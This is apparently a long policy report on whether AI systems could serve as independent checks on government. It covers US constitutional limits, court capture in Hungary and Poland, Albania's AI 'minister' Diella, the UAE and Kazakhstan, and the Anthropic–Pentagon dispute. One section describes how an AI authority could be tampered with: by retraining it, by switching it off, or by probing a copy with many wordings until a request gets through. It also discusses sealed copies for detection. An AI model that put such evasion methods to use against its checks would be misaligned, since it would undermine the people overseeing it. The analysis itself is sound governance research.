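Placing the system under Congress would conflict with *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). Congress had let the comptroller general determine spending cuts that the president then had to carry out. The Supreme Court struck this down because Congress could remove the comptroller general, and an officer who depends on Congress may not execute the laws. An AI system that ordered budget officials to release money would look very similar to that arrangement. A system placed under the courts could act only in lawsuits that somebody else had brought, and the spending disputes had stalled partly because nobody with the power to sue had sued.

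*Slaughter* leaves Congress a small opening because the Court declined to define executive power completely. The Congressional Research Service quotes the Court's remark that an agency exercises such power when it carries out a mandate "against private parties". Congress might argue that an authority over spending acts only against the government. The obvious reply is *Bowsher*, where the cuts also fell on the government's own agencies. Without a constitutional amendment, an American AI system under Congress could probably advise and raise alerts but not block a president.

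The rules on delegation are looser. Congress may delegate discretion if it provides an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, notes that the Court declined to tighten this test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). An instruction to stop agencies from holding money past its expiry date would easily meet it. The AI's supplier poses a larger difficulty. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set rules for their competitors, and it still objects to private parties wielding public power. A private company helped run the programme in *Consumers' Research*, but the Federal Communications Commission kept the final say. If a supplier could change an AI authority's decisions with an update, no such commission would have the final say over the supplier.

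Caputo thinks the common purpose of these recent rulings is to move power to people whom the public can identify and whose decisions it can follow. He agrees that government has become too hard to understand, but fears that the Court is weakening the expertise needed to deal with pandemics, climate change and AI itself. He would instead let agencies keep complex tools but make those tools easier to inspect. Each AI system would have a file recording its purpose, test results, monitoring and versions. When an update changed the rule the system applied in practice, the agency would have to follow the legal procedure for changing a rule. Judges would defer to an agency because it had audited its AI properly, not because of its expertise.

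This would help with the replacement of models, because the legal test would be whether an update changed decisions, regardless of whether the supplier renamed the model. Congress also retains some power to require such steps. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies, and suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of commissioners, or a supermajority, before an agency acts. A similar rule could require a minority member's consent to change a model. But such rules can paralyse an agency. When Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, too few members remained for the board to decide cases.

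### European rules on automated decisions

In decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, France's Constitutional Council upheld a law that let public bodies make some decisions about individuals by algorithm alone, subject to conditions. The body must tell the person that an algorithm made the decision, and if the person appeals, it must reconsider the decision without relying solely on the algorithm. The official responsible must also control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain in detail how it treated that person. The Council therefore ruled that an algorithm that can revise its own rules without that official's control and approval cannot be the sole basis for such a decision.

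The ruling would not directly apply to an AI authority over spending, which would restrain ministers rather than decide individual cases. But the Council's reasoning still creates a problem for the designers, who would want to keep everyone from tampering with the system, while the Council wanted an identifiable person to control every change. A fixed model that two branches could change only together might satisfy both aims, provided someone could explain its decisions.

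The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it helps judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case. Suppliers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. A non-binding explanatory recital in the Act adds that a human must make the final decision in court. The *National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as assisting judges, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

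The Act does not list auditing a government's budget as a high-risk use, and it exempts military and national security systems, where Rozenshtein and O'Keefe expect some of the worst abuses. European law would clearly obstruct an AI judge, but much less of it applies to an AI system that blocks a minister.

### How Hungary and Poland captured their constitutional courts

In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament, enough to amend the constitution alone. Until then, each party had an equal place on the committee that nominated judges to the Constitutional Court. Fidesz made places on the committee proportional to the parties' seats in parliament, so it could nominate judges without the opposition's agreement. That autumn the Court struck down a retroactive 98 percent tax on severance payments. Within weeks, parliament took away most of the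 Court's power to review tax and budget laws. In 2011 it enlarged the Court from 11 judges to 15 and filled the new places.

The government then turned to the ordinary courts. It lowered the judges' retirement age from 70 to 62, which forced out more than 200 judges, including many court presidents. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against the change in November 2012, but by then others held many of the senior posts. In March 2013 a further amendment removed the legal force of the Constitutional Court's rulings from before 2012. Fidesz broke few formal rules in making these changes because it had the power to rewrite them.

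Poland's Law and Justice party won a majority in October 2015 but could not amend the constitution, so it relied on ordinary statutes and refusals to act. The outgoing parliament had elected five judges to the Constitutional Tribunal, two of them for seats that were not yet vacant. President Andrzej Duda swore in none of them. The new majority elected five judges of its own, and within days he had sworn them in, although the Tribunal held that three of the earlier judges had been validly elected.

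A Polish statute of December 2015 required the Constitutional Tribunal to hear major cases with at least 13 of its 15 judges, decide them by a two-thirds majority and take cases in order of arrival. These rules would have delayed any challenge to the new government's laws, including the statute itself. The Tribunal struck down the statute in March 2016, but the prime minister refused to publish the ruling, which kept it from taking effect under Polish law. By the end of that year, a judge elected by the new majority was president of the Tribunal.

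Repairing the Tribunal was slow. Law and Justice lost its majority in October 2023, but Duda remained president. In October 2024 he sent the reform bills that the new parliament had passed to the Tribunal itself for review. By then the new government had stopped publishing the Tribunal's rulings, as the Law and Justice government had done before it. Nearly nine years had passed since the disputed appointments, more than four times the two years assumed in the model of capture for repairing a human check.

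### The dismissed inspectors general

American presidents can disable some watchdogs much faster. An inspector general works inside a department, investigates waste and misconduct there, and reports to both the department's head and Congress. On 24 January 2025, the White House dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, citing changing priorities. Trump did not give the 30 days' notice or the detailed reasons for each removal required by a statute that Congress had strengthened in 2022.

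Eight of the inspectors general sued. In September 2025 a federal judge found that the dismissals had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate the plaintiffs because the president could give proper notice and dismiss them again a month later. The statute therefore protected them for at most 30 days, and in practice they did not get even that. In October 2025 the White House budget office withheld money from the council that supports inspectors general across the government, and several inspectors general's websites went offline for a time.

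The offices survived. Deputies became acting heads, and the staff could continue their investigations, though under leaders who knew their predecessors had been dismissed. Some of the dismissed officials described their work in court and to reporters.

### South Korea, where people refused

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea. A military decree banned political activity, including the National Assembly's, and soldiers entered the Assembly building. Under the constitution, a president must lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's members demands it, so the outcome depended on whether legislators could meet. Some legislators climbed fences to get past the police. At about one in the morning, the 190 who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it a few hours later.

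Soldiers and officials had made that vote possible. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to drag legislators out of the chamber, which his troops did not do. A colonel told reinforcements to stop before they crossed a bridge on the way to the Assembly. The deputy head of the intelligence service testified that he declined to help arrest politicians. Forethought thinks such refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025, it credited citizens who resisted and soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

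Half-hearted obedience is hard to program. Few of these people had a settled legal opinion at midnight. They asked for clarification or moved slowly, and the Assembly voted in the meantime. A law-following system that refused only clear violations might have obeyed at first, since a president can lawfully declare martial law in some circumstances. The people also hesitated in different places and for different reasons, which copies of one model would probably not do.

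The formal check also came close to failing. When the Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, only six of the Constitutional Court's nine seats were filled, and removal takes six votes, so one loyal judge could have kept him in office. Two more judges joined at the turn of the year, and all eight voted to remove him. The case is weak evidence of how often officials refuse unlawful orders, because people remember the coups that failed through such refusals and forget most of the unlawful orders that officials quietly carried out.

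### Whether legal independence produces real independence

Studies comparing many countries have found mixed results for legal independence. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992), which covered up to 72 countries, found that greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, how often governments replaced the central bank's governor was a better predictor of inflation. *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence* (Feld and Voigt, 2003) found that, across 57 countries, judges' independence in practice was associated with faster economic growth, but their independence on paper was not.

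Economic outcomes are an indirect test, since many other things affect inflation and growth. *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2013) looked instead at who became head of regulatory agencies in Western Europe. Agencies with more legal independence were more independent of politics by this measure, but the strength of the rule of law and the number of political actors who could block a change in the law also mattered. This fits Hungary, where one party could amend the constitution alone.

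Ennser-Jedenastik (2016), in *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, studied about 700 senior appointments at more than 100 agencies in 16 Western European countries. The more independent an agency was on paper, the more likely a new head was to have ties to a governing party. One possible explanation is that ministers choose an agency's head more carefully when they won't be able to give the agency orders. Another is that legislatures give the most independence to the most powerful agencies, where parties would want their own people anyway.

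If the first explanation is right, then the harder a legislature makes it to retrain an AI authority, the more a governing party gains from shaping the original training. Melton and Ginsburg (2014) found that, among the constitutional protections for judges, only the rules on selection and removal increased independence in practice. The equivalent rules for AI would cover who chooses the model and who can replace it.

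### Which lessons carry over to AI

Most of the methods that leaders used against human watchdogs have a close counterpart for software.

| Method | Human example | Counterpart for an AI authority |
|---|---|---|
| Control who joins | Hungary's nominating committee, 2010 | Choose the supplier or the training data |
| Add members | Hungary's court grows from 11 judges to 15, 2011 | Add more AI systems and follow the majority |
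| Narrow the mandate | Hungary's limits on reviewing tax and budget laws, 2010 | Cut off access to some accounts |
| Slow the work | Poland's rules on attendance and the order of cases, 2015 | Reduce computing power or require a long queue |
| Ignore the result | Poland's unpublished ruling, 2016 | Tell officials not to carry out orders |
| Dismiss the watchdog | US inspectors general, 2025 | Switch the system off or replace it |

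An AI system has no tenure to rely on and no reputation to protect. A judge who suddenly started approving everything a president did would lose the respect of colleagues and former students, and might care about that, but a model retrained to do the same would lose nothing. It also could not sue, as the inspectors general did, or call a reporter. The law would have to give someone else, such as the opposition's leaders in each chamber, the right to go to court when the executive tampered with the system.

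Attackers can also practise on a copy of an AI authority. A president's staff could try thousands of wordings for a hold on spending until the system let one through, then submit only that version. They cannot find out in advance which argument or threat would move a particular judge. Keeping the model secret would make such practice harder, but it would also stop outside auditors from examining it.

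Copies help defenders too. A court and the opposition could each keep a sealed copy of the version the legislature approved and run it on the same records as the working system. Different results would suggest that someone had changed the model or its data. If so, engineers could restore the approved version in hours, whereas nobody could restore Poland's Tribunal of 2015. However, a sealed copy would not reveal a flaw that was present from the start. Someone must also have the legal power to order the restoration. If only the president, or an office the president controlled, had that power, the sealed copy would show the tampering but nobody else could order it reversed. The statute should therefore name a court that can order the restoration at the request of a minority in the legislature.

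Switching off an AI authority would stop its work more completely than dismissing an inspector general does, because no deputy or staff would remain to continue it. The statute can reduce the temptation to do this by specifying what happens while the system is off. For example, if funds stayed available during that time, a president who wanted them to expire would gain nothing by switching it off.

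## AI systems that have been given public office

These safeguards are all designed for an AI authority that a legislature sets up by statute and wants to last. But governments, or bodies they own, chose the AI systems that already hold public posts and kept control of them. Albania has an AI "minister" called Diella, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has made an AI system an adviser to its cabinet, and Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund has put one on its board.

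### A minister in name

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped Albanians find services on e-Albania, the government's online portal. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that it would manage and award all public tenders, and that these would become "100% free of corruption". Public contracts are a long-standing source of scandal in Albania, which hopes to join the EU by 2030. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* noted that the government had not explained how people would supervise the system or what would stop someone from manipulating it.

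Rama argued for Diella on the grounds that it had no family. He calls Albania a "country of cousins", where everyone knows someone and officials struggle to treat people impartially, according to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa*. On 18 September, the government showed parliament a video in which the avatar made the same argument. Opposition members banged on their desks and shouted, and the speaker stopped the session after 25 minutes. Socialist members then approved the new government without the usual debate, so nobody had to explain to parliament that day how Diella would choose between bids.

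Diella's legal status is much weaker than the announcement suggested. Albania's constitution allows only people who could sit in parliament to become ministers. President Bajram Begaj's decree instead gave Prime Minister Rama the added responsibility of creating and running a virtual AI minister.

The opposition Democratic Party still considered the decree unconstitutional. Periskopi's *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional* reported that the party would ask the Constitutional Court to review it, along with a change to parliament's rules that only the majority had supported. Neither El País nor IntelliNews mentioned a ruling in the long accounts of the affair they published months later. The legal question may therefore remain open, though it matters little while Diella has no legal powers.

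Opposition politicians also asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped a fraud, and suggested, "The programmer?" Under the decree, Rama would have to account for the system, which is a fair answer about political responsibility but not about crime. A prosecutor who suspects a human minister of rigging a tender can look for a motive, a payment or a message. If Diella favoured a company, the prosecutor would have to find out whether someone had arranged it or the software had made a bad choice.

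Rama described a much smaller role on another occasion. El País, which does not date the remark, quotes him as saying that the government was not delegating to Diella the responsibility to govern or to take final decisions, and that the system would process data and give fast answers. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* likewise reported that procurement would not be left exclusively to Diella. These accounts are hard to reconcile with a promise that Diella would award every tender. Diella would be an independent AI authority, at least formally, if it awarded tenders itself, but an ordinary case of branch-controlled AI if it supplied answers to officials.

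### The case against the agency's leaders

The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed Diella. The agency also runs e-Albania and other government systems that hold sensitive data, and it makes some of its own purchases under state secrecy (Tirana Times, *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus*, 2026).

On 16 December 2025 Albania's special prosecutors for corruption and organised crime (SPAK) announced an investigation into AKSHI's tenders. A court put the agency's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, under house arrest. Tirana Times reported measures against eight people in all, including two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj, whom prosecutors accuse of directing the scheme.

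Prosecutors have examined 19 procedures with a combined ceiling of about €59 million. They allege that officials and businessmen chose the winners in advance, inflated the value of contracts and threatened competitors. They also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen tenders.

No court has ruled on these allegations. Albanian prosecutors can name someone as a defendant while still investigating, and ask for a trial only later. As of August 2026, they had charged the two officials but indicted nobody, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which drew on work by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists.

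The case has moved slowly since the first arrests. JavaNews' *Lirohet nga arresti shtëpiak ish-zv.drejtoresha e AKSHI-t* reported that in March 2026 a court replaced Delibashi's house arrest with a duty to report to the police and a ban on leaving the country. Karçanaj remained under house arrest and in April asked the High Court to lift it, according to JavaNews' *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t rekurs në Gjykatën e Lartë*. French authorities arrested Beqiraj in July after he flew a light aircraft into restricted airspace near a nuclear power plant, and Albanian police caught Agasi in August. A court approved the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, but an appeal court later rejected part of the prosecutors' request. In November the investigation was still under way, and Karçanaj was reporting to prosecutors under a court order, according to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj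 appears before SPAK*.

None of this establishes that anyone tampered with Diella. IntelliNews states that the system's development was not among the suspect tenders, and the accusations concern contracts, threats and money, not software. More lurid claims also warrant caution. Tirana Times contrasts the real investigation with stories about Diella that had spread some weeks earlier, and it traces those stories partly to a Russian television host and legislator whom the EU and the United States have sanctioned for disinformation.

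The case shows that the people who build and run an AI watchdog can be suspected of the offence it is supposed to prevent. If the allegations are true, AKSHI's leaders would have had the access to alter a procurement system and a motive to do so.

The allegations also suggest that Diella might not have caught much even if it had worked as intended. According to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*, prosecutors suspect that officials favoured certain companies through unlawful selection criteria. Software that accurately compared each bid with such criteria would pick the favoured company and record the decision as correct. It could not detect that a rival had withdrawn an appeal out of fear. To detect a scheme like this, a system would need to check many tenders for repeat winners, above-market prices and sudden withdrawals of appeals. Someone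 would then have to interview the rival to find out why it withdrew.

In Albania human prosecutors did that work. They also accused the deputy prime minister, Belinda Balluku, of violating equality in public tenders, and asked for her suspension about two months after Diella joined the government. El País reports that the Constitutional Court barred her from exercising her functions in February 2026, and that Rama criticised the ruling and refused to have parliament lift her immunity. Her case is separate from AKSHI's, and the accusation is likewise unproven. But it shows that prosecutors and courts can check procurement with legal force, and that a governing majority can limit that check. Andi Hoxhaj, a law lecturer at King's College London, told El País that SPAK leads the fight against high-level corruption and that it is too early to judge Diella.

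### What Diella decides now

On the available evidence, Diella does not yet decide any tenders. In their 2026 statements, Rama and his ministers describe AI procurement as still to come.

In March, Rama said that the country should complete the reform in 2027, according to NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026). In May he complained of an impression that Diella had done its earlier work and then gone to sleep. He said that local experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications, that the World Bank had approved them without objections, and that the government was now ready to build an electronic procurement system with AI. Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike* quotes these remarks and also reports him saying that ministries no longer run tenders, which would mean that human ministers do not award contracts either. He said that the work had moved to a central purchasing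 body, other agencies and local governments.

The start date is unclear. According to *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an undated release from the government's Media and Information Agency, economy minister Delina Ibrahimaj aimed to bring AI into procurement by autumn of the following year. But according to the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026), published on 7 October, she said its use would begin that autumn. If the release dates from 2026, the two differ by a year. The later date looks more likely, because it fits Rama's target of 2027 and in November he was still describing the work as a beginning.

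That month the government presented a new model of centralised procurement. According to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*, AI will analyse risk and prepare documents, and Diella will manage a virtual file for each business so that companies no longer have to collect paperwork before they bid. These are useful administrative jobs, and the risk analysis could become a real check if it alerted an independent body to suspicious tenders, but the description leaves out who would receive the alerts.

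Rama also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella on a range of procurement processes. He said the process would not be "closed off on Diella's screen", contrary to what the government had first suggested, and that anyone with concerns could check it by hand. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as hoping that losing bidders would inspect every page and gradually come to believe that the right companies had won.

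This is an improvement on the original promise, because losing companies have a strong motive to find mistakes and know the market better than most officials. The right to inspect the file will help only if the file includes the criteria and the reasons for the result, and if companies feel safe enough to complain. Rama still hopes for a procurement process run entirely by AI. In 24 Orë's *Rama*, he calls it a dream of his and says that it is complicated but that the government is working on it.

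### Who controls Diella

The four questions that distinguish the two designs make the change since 2025 easier to see.

| Question | The promise of September 2025 | The position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start the check | Diella, which would manage every tender | Officials, losing bidders and prosecutors |
| Whose decision binds | Diella's | The human officials' who award the contract |
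| Who can overrule it | The government did not say | The procurement appeals commission and the courts |
| Who can retrain or switch off the system | The government through AKSHI, and the suppliers | The same |

The original plan would not have made Diella independent of the government. AKSHI wrote the workflows and scripts that guide Diella's answers, and Microsoft provided the underlying language models from OpenAI. The government could therefore change Diella's instructions without asking parliament, and the two American companies could alter or withdraw the model. Diella might have been independent of an ordinary minister who wanted to steer a contract to a relative, but not of the prime minister, whom the decree made responsible for running it.

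That distinction has some practical value. A head of government who wants tenders free of corruption could use such a system to keep subordinates from stealing, much as Rozenshtein's imagined president would use an oracle to supervise officials. But the system does not protect the public if the corruption starts with the head of government, and it makes all procurement easier to control from one office.

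In October 2025 Rama also announced that Diella would have 83 "children", AI assistants that would help his Socialist Party's members of parliament follow debates. If an executive agency builds and runs assistants for legislators, it can influence what they notice and how they respond to the government they are supposed to question. The opposition would have to find its own tools. CAIRO, the office O'Keefe proposes for Congress, would avoid both problems.

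### An adviser in the Emirates and a director in Kazakhstan

On 20 June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced that the country's National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. It would also join the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. Its job is to analyse decisions while ministers consider them and to give technical advice.

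An advisory member has no vote, so the system has the lowest of the four grades of power. Sheikh Mohammed created the seat after consulting the country's president, and he could presumably abolish it the same way, since no elected body had to approve it. The announcement listed tasks for the system but no decision that its advice had changed.

Ministers may well benefit from quick analysis, and they remain free to ignore it. The greater risk is putting one system on so many boards. Directors of a state company and the ministers who oversee it would get advice from the same source, so a single error or slanted instruction could mislead both, even though the system has no formal power.

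Kazakhstan went further in October 2025, when its sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave a board seat to an AI system called SKAI. The fund holds the state's stakes in oil, uranium, railways and other industries. It described SKAI as an independent member with a vote. The government, the fund's only shareholder, appoints the board and can dismiss it, and the prime minister chairs the board.

In company law, an independent director is normally someone who does not work for the company or depend on its owner. SKAI runs on technology that the fund and the state control, and it relies on the fund's records, so it is less independent than an outside director with a career elsewhere. A human director who disagreed with the prime minister could also resign and explain why in public.

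SKAI has one vote among several, so it could change a result only when the human directors were almost evenly divided. Outsiders would know this had happened only if the fund published how each member voted. The vote's legal force is also doubtful, because Kazakhstan's general law on joint-stock companies reserves board seats for natural persons. Unless a special rule exempts the fund, someone could challenge a resolution that passed only because of SKAI's vote. If the vote did count, SKAI would come closer than Diella to holding power in its own right, but it would be helping to run a state company rather than checking the government that owns it.

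More capable software would not make any of these systems more independent, because the same people would still appoint it, write its instructions and decide whether to keep it. It might even help those people, since more convincing reasons would make a rigged decision harder to challenge. But a more capable Diella could find suspicious patterns that today's officials miss, and a future system might refuse a corrupt instruction from the people who run it. The three cases offer no evidence about such refusals, because none of the governments has reported giving its system an order it ought to refuse. They also offer no evidence about how an AI authority would fare if two branches had to agree before anyone could retrain it.

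Once Albania's new procurement system is running, it could flag a bid from a company with friends in the government. If losing bidders really can inspect the file by hand, they will be able to see whether officials investigated the warning, explained why they rejected it, or awarded the contract anyway.

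## AI tools already used by governments, and who controls them

Officials use most government AI systems for tasks such as sorting claims, drafting letters and searching case law, and these systems have no title like Diella's. Legally, each branch controls the AI tools it uses. In practice, it controls a tool only if neither the supplier nor another branch can take it away or change how it behaves.

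### What the three branches report

The fullest American list of government AI uses is an inventory that OMB, the president's budget office, published on GitHub in April 2026. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports that it lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up 105 percent from 1,757 the year before. FedScoop reported growth of nearly 70 percent, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,100, probably from a later count.

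The total of 3,611 uses is a poor measure of how much agencies rely on AI. Agencies had deployed or piloted only 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), and FedScoop noted that about 9 percent of the total had been retired. The inventory also leaves out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies report ordinary commercial products separately, in consolidated form, so the total may omit a chatbot used throughout a department even though it counts a trial with ten users as one use.

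The 445 uses that agencies classify as high-impact are a better guide to the stakes, because they can shape decisions with legal or material consequences. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* attributes 215 of them to Veterans Affairs, 114 to Justice and 55 to Homeland Security, together 86 percent of the total. But agencies classify their own uses, and they have some reason to apply the label sparingly because it brings extra duties, such as testing before use.

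Congress and the courts do not report to OMB and set their own rules. The House of Representatives' administrative office banned Microsoft's Copilot in March 2024 because it might leak House data to outside cloud services. In September 2025 the House announced a trial of a better-protected version for up to 6,000 staff. In March 2026 the Senate's sergeant-at-arms, whose office runs the Senate's computers, cleared aides to use ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot for official work such as research, summaries and drafts.

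The federal judiciary's interim guidance, issued in July 2025, allows judges and their staff to use AI but warns them not to delegate core judicial work, such as deciding a case. Each court can write more detailed rules. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) points out that a judge may have no duty to disclose using AI. Some judges disclose it anyway. In 2024, Judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots whether installing a trampoline counts as landscaping and published their answers with his opinion.

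Other uses become public by accident. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew orders that contained invented quotations and other errors. In October, replying to letters from Senator Charles Grassley, they said that an intern had used ChatGPT and a law clerk had used Perplexity, and that the drafts had gone out without the usual checks. This is roughly how accountability should work under branch-controlled AI, since lawyers noticed the mistakes, the judges withdrew their own orders and a legislator asked them to explain. But these mistakes were crude, and lawyers would find it much harder to spot a system that slightly favoured one side.

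Schneier and Sanders report that by the end of 2024, 20 percent of staff in American state legislatures said they used AI, and another 40 percent were considering it. This is a share of state employees, while the figure for the executive is a count of federal projects, so comparing them cannot show how far ahead the executive is. Neither figure measures how capable the tools are or how often anyone uses them.

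### Checking bodies with tools of their own

Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts, which audits the government on behalf of Congress, has used a program called Alice for most of the past decade. Alice scans new federal tender notices each day for warning signs, such as terms that shut out competitors, and emails the results to the court's auditors. An auditor who finds a real problem can question the agency, which may correct the notice. The auditor can also take the case to the court's members, who can suspend the tender.

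Alice only alerts officials, but it can be useful because its warnings go to people outside the executive who have the legal power to act on them. Brazil's comptroller general, who belongs to the executive, first developed the program and shared it with the court. That origin matters less once the court's own staff can change what Alice looks for. Counting suspended tenders would overstate the software's contribution, because auditors would have found some of the faults without it.

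The French tax administration built an AI model, LLaMandement, to sort and summarise the thousands of amendments that legislators propose to budget bills, so that officials can prepare the government's response faster. Schneier and Sanders describe the model as helping Parliament consider amendments, but it most directly helps civil servants in the executive. The tax administration adapted it from Llama, Meta's open-weight model, and published the result. Legislators could download it too, but they would need engineers to adapt it for their own purposes.

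Italy's Chamber of Deputies commissioned its own AI tools and presented them in July 2025. One helps deputies draft amendments, and another supports the researchers who brief them. A deputy who can draft a sound amendment without a ministry's help depends less on the government, but still needs a majority to pass it.

A vote also does not guarantee that anyone has looked closely at the text. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an ordinance on water meters. The councillor who had proposed it revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. Schneier and Sanders call it the first law written entirely by AI. The councillors remained answerable for it, although most of them had not known how it was drafted.

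### Who supplies the tools, and who sees new models first

Anthropic's 2025 agreement with GSA, the government's purchasing agency, covers all three branches, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). An executive agency therefore negotiated terms for Congress and the courts, which are supposed to check the executive. They can buy elsewhere, but they might not get GSA's discounts.

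The executive also gets some models earlier. Forethought mentions an executive order that gives parts of the government access to new models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. There is a good case for early access, because people who defend government networks need to know what attackers will soon be able to do. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before it released its Mythos model to anyone outside the company in April 2026, and it later gave government partners access.

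But if suppliers released four major models a year and gave the executive each one 30 days early, the executive would have the better model for about a third of the year. This would matter most in a crisis, when Congress or a court might have only days to respond. Congress could ask for the same early access for its own technical staff. O'Keefe warns Congress against depending on executive bodies, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for information about AI.

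Suppliers may see very little of what governments do with their models. Forethought notes that contracts often require zero data retention, so the supplier keeps no record of users' prompts or the model's responses. Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security users, gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores or the Defense Department's prompts.

This secrecy protects a branch from its supplier and from the other branches. In leak investigations during Trump's first term, the Justice Department obtained communications records of two members of Congress and 43 congressional staff from phone and technology companies. If an AI supplier kept a committee's prompts, the department could demand those too. But a supplier that keeps no records cannot tell whether an agency is using its model to spy on the president's opponents. To find out, someone outside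 the agency would need access to the agency's own logs.

The way a government pays its suppliers can also bias a tool. Schneier and Sanders describe a Medicare programme that rewards vendors for using AI to quickly reject requests for treatment considered wasteful, which critics call a bounty on denying care. Officials chose that policy and must answer for it, but the payments give vendors a reason to make their software refuse more requests than the policy requires.

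### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In 2026 Anthropic and the US executive branch fought openly over control of Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the model since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

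That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

Klein writes in *The AI laden future we feared is already here* that the talks collapsed over bulk commercial data. An agency can legally buy scattered records about people, so analysing them might not count as surveillance under the law. But AI could combine the records into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

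On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term in all its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, before the deadline had passed, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave some of them six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

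The department formalised the designation on 3 March under two statutes. Anthropic challenged them in separate courts, with opposite results.

| | Case in California | Case in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | Federal appeals court, three judges |
| What Anthropic challenged | The ban across government, the ban on business with contractors, and the designation under a law that dates from 2010 | The designation under a procurement law of 2018 |
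| First ruling | 26 March 2026: an injunction against all three measures | 8 April 2026: a refusal to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August 2026: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September 2026: for the department, by two votes to one |
| Effect | Agencies may not carry out the bans but may choose other suppliers | The department may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work |

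In August, Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had punished it without a fair procedure. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, a senior official, called Anthropic a threat to national security. Michael wrote the memo after Trump and Hegseth had announced their measures. Two days after the date on the memo, he emailed the company to say that they were "very close" to a deal.

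However, Lin rejected Anthropic's separation-of-powers claim, finding that the company had not shown that the president lacked authority to order every agency to stop using its products. Anthropic won because the government had punished it for criticism, and the ruling puts no general limit on the president's power to tell agencies which AI to avoid.

The Washington judges put more weight on military need. Their April order left the designation in force (reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they compared the financial risk to one company with the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. At the May hearing, one of them called the model "a fundamental black box" (quoted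 in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but said the legal test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The majority also found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had written the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

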